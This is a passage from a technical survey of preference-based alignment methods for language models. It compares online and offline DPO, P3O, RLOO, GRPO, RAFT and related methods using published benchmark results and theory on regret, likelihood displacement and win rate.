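The best independent evidence on SPIN is still the one-round experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which SPIN did better on AlpacaEval and DPO did better on the leaderboard. Later papers, including Wang and colleagues' paper on SPACE, compare SPIN with SFT or other self-play methods, not with DPO trained on labelled pairs.

Nobody outside the P3O team seems to have compared P3O with DPO on a language model. *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) uses P3O with joint clipping, but its two samples are candidate solutions to an optimisation problem, and the better one has the lower objective value.

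RLOO offers indirect evidence of how P3O compares with DPO, because with two fresh samples it gives each pair the same weight as unclipped P3O. In the Cohere study, two-sample RLOO beat offline DPO with Pythia by 7.6 points on summaries and 8.6 on conversations, and the two methods tied with Llama. Clipping may not change these results much. In the same study, PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it helped slightly. P3O's clipping limits are tighter than PPO's, so this finding may not fully apply to P3O.

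*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) argues that P3O and DPO need more samples because they treat a whole response as one action. This is plausible for long responses, but the Cohere results do not support it. A policy gradient that treated the response as one action scored 70.7, 37.9 and 55.3 in the three Cohere settings, while a token-by-token version scored 70.4, 36.4 and 52.3. These results support the P3O team's doubts about the value of token-by-token credit.

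### Fresh responses matter more than the loss

RAFT, P3O and online DPO all learn from the current model's responses, so their lead over offline DPO could come from the data rather than the loss. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) separated the two by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same loss and changing only the source of the responses.

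In their setup, a copy of the model, refreshed every $s$ training steps, generates the responses. With $s = 1$, DPO is fully online. In the offline version, the copy never changes, so every response comes from the initial model. This is a favorable version of offline DPO, because its data match the policy at the start of training.

The team trained separate models for mathematics and for following instructions. A program checked the mathematical answers, and a reward model with 8 billion parameters scored the responses to instructions. The highest-scoring instruction response in each group became the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. An older version of GPT-4 judged responses on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for length on AlpacaEval 2.

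| Method | Steps between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.3 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 59.4 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | not tested | 78.7 | 60.7 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 55.0 |

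Offline DPO achieved only about half of online DPO's improvement on Math500 and AlpacaEval. On mathematics, however, online DPO worked as well when the copy of the model generating responses was updated every 100 steps as when it was updated at every step. Less frequent updates make training more efficient, since many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the latest update.

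Changing the loss had a smaller and less consistent effect. Online DPO and GRPO were level on mathematics, and online DPO led on the other two benchmarks, but GRPO led on Arena-Hard by 54.3 to 50.4 when GPT-4o was the judge. Lanchantin and colleagues define the GRPO advantage as the reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the spread. This matches the RLOO advantage up to a constant factor, which makes their version of GRPO a many-sample relative of P3O. The experiment may therefore be the closest to an independent test of P3O's approach against online DPO, and neither method was consistently better.

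*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by comparing policies at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Online training generally did better at every level of divergence and had a much higher peak. According to a summary in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the gap appeared with several kinds of loss and persisted in larger models.

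### Does online training need new labels?

New responses need labels, and human labelling is expensive. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* also contains an experiment that helps to show how much the new labels contribute. The experiment used a 3-billion-parameter model, with the 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. Every method except SFT had a budget of about 77,000 labels from the reward model.

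Offline DPO used all the labels on fixed pairs. The iterative method used 25,000 on fixed pairs and 52,000 on new responses over three rounds. Two versions of *rejection sampling optimisation* (RSO) used only labels on the fixed pairs. They trained their own reward model on these labels, sampled new responses, and ran DPO on pairs that this model had ranked. Ordinary RSO tries to sample from the KL-regularised optimum in one step. Almost all samples from the initial model are too poor for that, so multi-step RSO approaches the optimum in stages.

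| Method | Judge's labels on new responses | Judge's score | Judge's score on another dataset's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | None | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | None | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | None | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Iterative DPO | 52,000 | 2.67 | 2.46 |

Multi-step RSO achieved more than four fifths of iterative DPO's lead over offline DPO without any new labels from the judge. Its responses were no longer than offline DPO's, so length does not explain the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from sampling again and ranking the new samples with a learned reward model. However, the judge was also a reward model, and people may disagree with a learned reward model more often than this judge did.

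A reward model can learn more from the same labels than DPO does. One explanation is that judging a response is easier to learn than writing one, so the reward model generalises better to new responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) supports this with experiments in which a separately trained preference model classified newly generated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. However, *DDO-RM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) summarises theoretical work in which reward models do better when the reward is simpler than the policy, but direct training can do better when the reward model cannot represent the true reward.

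### Why greedy online training can work

Theorists call online DPO *greedy* because it samples from its current policy without seeking out responses whose quality is uncertain. It could therefore miss good responses that the policy rarely generates. Kang (2026) argues in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* that greedy methods look worse in theory than in practice because theorists have judged them by too strict a standard.

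The usual measure, KL-regularised regret, is how far the learned policy falls short of the KL-regularised optimum. It is zero only when the two distributions match. Kang's alternative, *temperature-zero regret*, measures only how much worse the response with the highest learned reward is than the truly best one.

Suppose the learned rewards in the toy example are 0, 1 and 1.1 instead of 0, 1 and 2. C still has the highest learned reward, so the temperature-zero regret is zero. But with $\beta = 1$, the resulting policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.26, 0.43 and 0.31 instead of the optimal 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Its average reward is 1.05, compared with 1.35 for the optimal policy, and its KL-regularised regret is 0.09.

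In earlier theory, the total KL-regularised regret of greedy online training could grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Kang proves that the total temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed limit, however long training runs. The proof also covers online DPO, provided that DPO minimises its loss exactly in every round. For offline training on the reference model's responses, the expected regret shrinks exponentially with the number of comparisons.

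The proof assumes that the learner can represent the true reward and that the best response to every prompt beats all others by a minimum margin. The margin assumption is reasonable for an arithmetic problem, but a request for a poem has many nearly equal answers, so the margin is tiny and the guarantee becomes weak. The theorem does little to explain why online DPO beats offline DPO, because it gives both a favourable guarantee. It also applies to the response that a learned reward ranks first, whereas users normally get a sample from the policy.

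### Falling likelihoods

In the earlier example, Policies 1 and 2 had the same DPO loss, although Policy 2 made the chosen response less likely. This also happens in practice. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) cites four papers in which DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Researchers have attributed this to the similarity of the two responses, unequal update sizes, and the shift of probability to the most likely response when training pushes down an unlikely one.

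Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the loss itself. They show that, averaged over all possible pairs, DPO's loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms. The first raises or lowers each response's log-probability according to a score:

$$s(y) = P(y \text{ beats a random response}) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the random response comes from the toy reference model, the scores are −0.145 for A, 0.069 for B and 0.260 for C. The second term, which does not depend on the labels, keeps the implicit rewards of all responses close together and so holds the policy near the reference model.

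Ordinary DPO estimates both terms from the labelled pairs alone, so the second term does not restrain responses outside the dataset. In the example, the second term is the same for both policies on the one labelled pair. But over all pairs from the reference model with $\beta = 1$, the second term is 0.039 for Policy 1 and 0.155 for Policy 2, so the full loss is clearly lower for Policy 1.

No one can compute this term over all possible texts. Guo and colleagues' method, PRO (not the ranking method of the same name), therefore treats all responses outside the dataset as a single response, with a probability of 1 minus the total probability of the labelled responses. In the toy example, that single response would be A. This adds almost no computation to DPO. Guo and colleagues report that PRO prevents the problem and performs at least as well as DPO.

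Fresh samples are another remedy. Policy 2 writes A most of the time, so online DPO would soon compare A with better responses and lower its probability. Raheja and Pochhi describe a hybrid, HyPO, that needs no labels for its fresh samples. It applies DPO's loss to the fixed pairs and uses the fresh samples only to estimate the KL divergence. In the example, the divergence is 0.23 for Policy 1 and 0.34 for Policy 2, so the penalty again favours Policy 1.

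A fall in the chosen response's likelihood can be harmless. If that response is the better of two poor ones, a good policy should generate both less often. The fall is a problem when the lost probability goes to worse responses.

### Do trained models rank pairs correctly?

A model trained on preference pairs should give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. Its *ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs for which it does. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) cites an analysis by Chen and colleagues (2024, a different team from SPIN's) of DPO's limited ability to correct rankings that the reference model gets wrong.

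The DPO formula suggests why. The policy ranks a pair correctly only if the margin between the implicit rewards exceeds

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}$$

Suppose the rejected response is 100 tokens shorter than the chosen one, so that the reference model gives it a log-probability about 22 higher, as in the T-SPIN example. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin must reach 2.2 before the model ranks the chosen response higher. By then the pair's weight in the gradient has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, so the pair has largely stopped influencing training before its order is corrected.

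A policy that exactly minimizes the DPO loss with unlimited data can rank every pair in the wrong order. At $\beta = 10$, the optimal policy in the toy example still makes A more likely than B and B more likely than C, so its ranking accuracy is zero. Low accuracy may therefore mean that the KL constraint is keeping the policy close to the reference model.

In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 410 million parameters on UltraFeedback. With DPO, its accuracy on new pairs was 52.4%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With their own method, which also uses a reward model, it was 56.0%. They call these results preliminary, and results from such a small model are weak evidence about larger ones.

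The 2024 study of the online–offline gap also found little correlation between a model's ranking accuracy and how well it writes. Models trained offline were better at classifying responses, while those trained online wrote better ones. A model can rank two given responses correctly and still generate neither of them, so I would treat ranking accuracy as a diagnostic rather than a measure of success.

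### Judging the methods by win rate

Zhang and Ranganath set two requirements for an evaluation measure. A response that people prefer more often must get a higher score, and each response must count in proportion to how often the model writes it. They prove that only *win rate*, possibly with the preference probabilities rescaled, meets both. Win rate is the probability that a response from the model beats one from a chosen opponent. Average reward qualifies if the Bradley–Terry model holds, but ranking accuracy on fixed pairs does not.

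Zhang and Ranganath then find that improving the objective of reinforcement learning on a correct reward also improves the win rate, apart from the effect of the KL penalty, but that improving DPO's objective doesn't necessarily do so. In an example with Bradley–Terry preferences, two policies have the same DPO loss, but one beats the reference model 59% of the time and the other only 40%. They therefore recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

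Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response of each pair has another limitation. Let $w(y)$ be the chance that $y$ beats a random response from the reference model. In the toy example it is 0.355 for A, 0.569 for B and 0.760 for C. If both responses in a pair come from the reference model, $y$ is the preferred one with probability $2\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,w(y)$. A model that fits these responses exactly has a win rate of

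$$2\,\mathbb{E}[w(y)^2] = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,\mathrm{Var}[w(y)]$$

with the average and variance taken over the reference model's responses. This comes to 55% in the toy example, whereas a policy that always answers C wins 76% of the time. More pairs from the same model cannot close that gap.

RAFT gets around this limit by repeating the process with new samples. But the formula also shows that its progress slows as the responses become more alike, because the variance falls and the next round gains less. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend more diverse responses for this kind of training.

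In their experiments, methods that optimise win rate directly did worse than theory would suggest because they were hard to train. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. They suggest running such methods with several random seeds. Most of the comparisons above rest on a single run, so their results are also less certain.

### What developers use

The Llama 3 recipe (rejection sampling with DPO) dates from 2024, and the R1 recipe (GRPO) from January 2025. Later in 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta called DPO and GRPO the gold standard for aligning language models. They were describing the field in general, and newer commercial models may use something else.

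*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* notes that Anthropic in 2022 and Meta in 2023 also collected new human comparisons of their latest models' outputs about once a week. For Llama 2, Meta started with 1.5 million existing pairs and added about 1.4 million new ones, a scale of iterative training that few academic experiments approach.

A single training run can also combine several kinds of feedback. Lanchantin and colleagues trained on both mathematics problems, checked by a program, and ordinary requests, scored by a reward model. This gave better average results across the two tasks than training on either alone.

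### Which method fits which data?

If the only available data is a set of good responses, SFT is the natural first step. SPIN can follow as long as the model's responses are still clearly worse than those in the dataset.

Offline DPO suits developers who have labelled pairs but lack the computing power to generate text. It works best when the pairs resemble what the model would write, and checking newly written answers can reveal failures that don't show up in the loss. If developers have enough computing power for sampling, the evidence favours training a reward model on the same pairs and using it to label fresh responses. The choice among online DPO, RLOO and P3O then seems to matter less, although P3O has the least independent evidence.

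RAFT is attractive when memory is limited or when developers want to inspect the training examples before training. It needs a reward model that reliably picks the best response. In the Cohere study, adding strong random noise to the rewards hurt RAFT much more than RLOO. Dong and colleagues had found RAFT more robust to noise than PPO, so its relative robustness depends on the method it is compared with.

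Many products collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response. None of the methods in the table can use such votes directly, but *Kahneman–Tversky optimisation* (KTO) and PRO can. Guo and colleagues report that PRO worked about as well with one positive vote for every hundred negative ones as with equal numbers of each.
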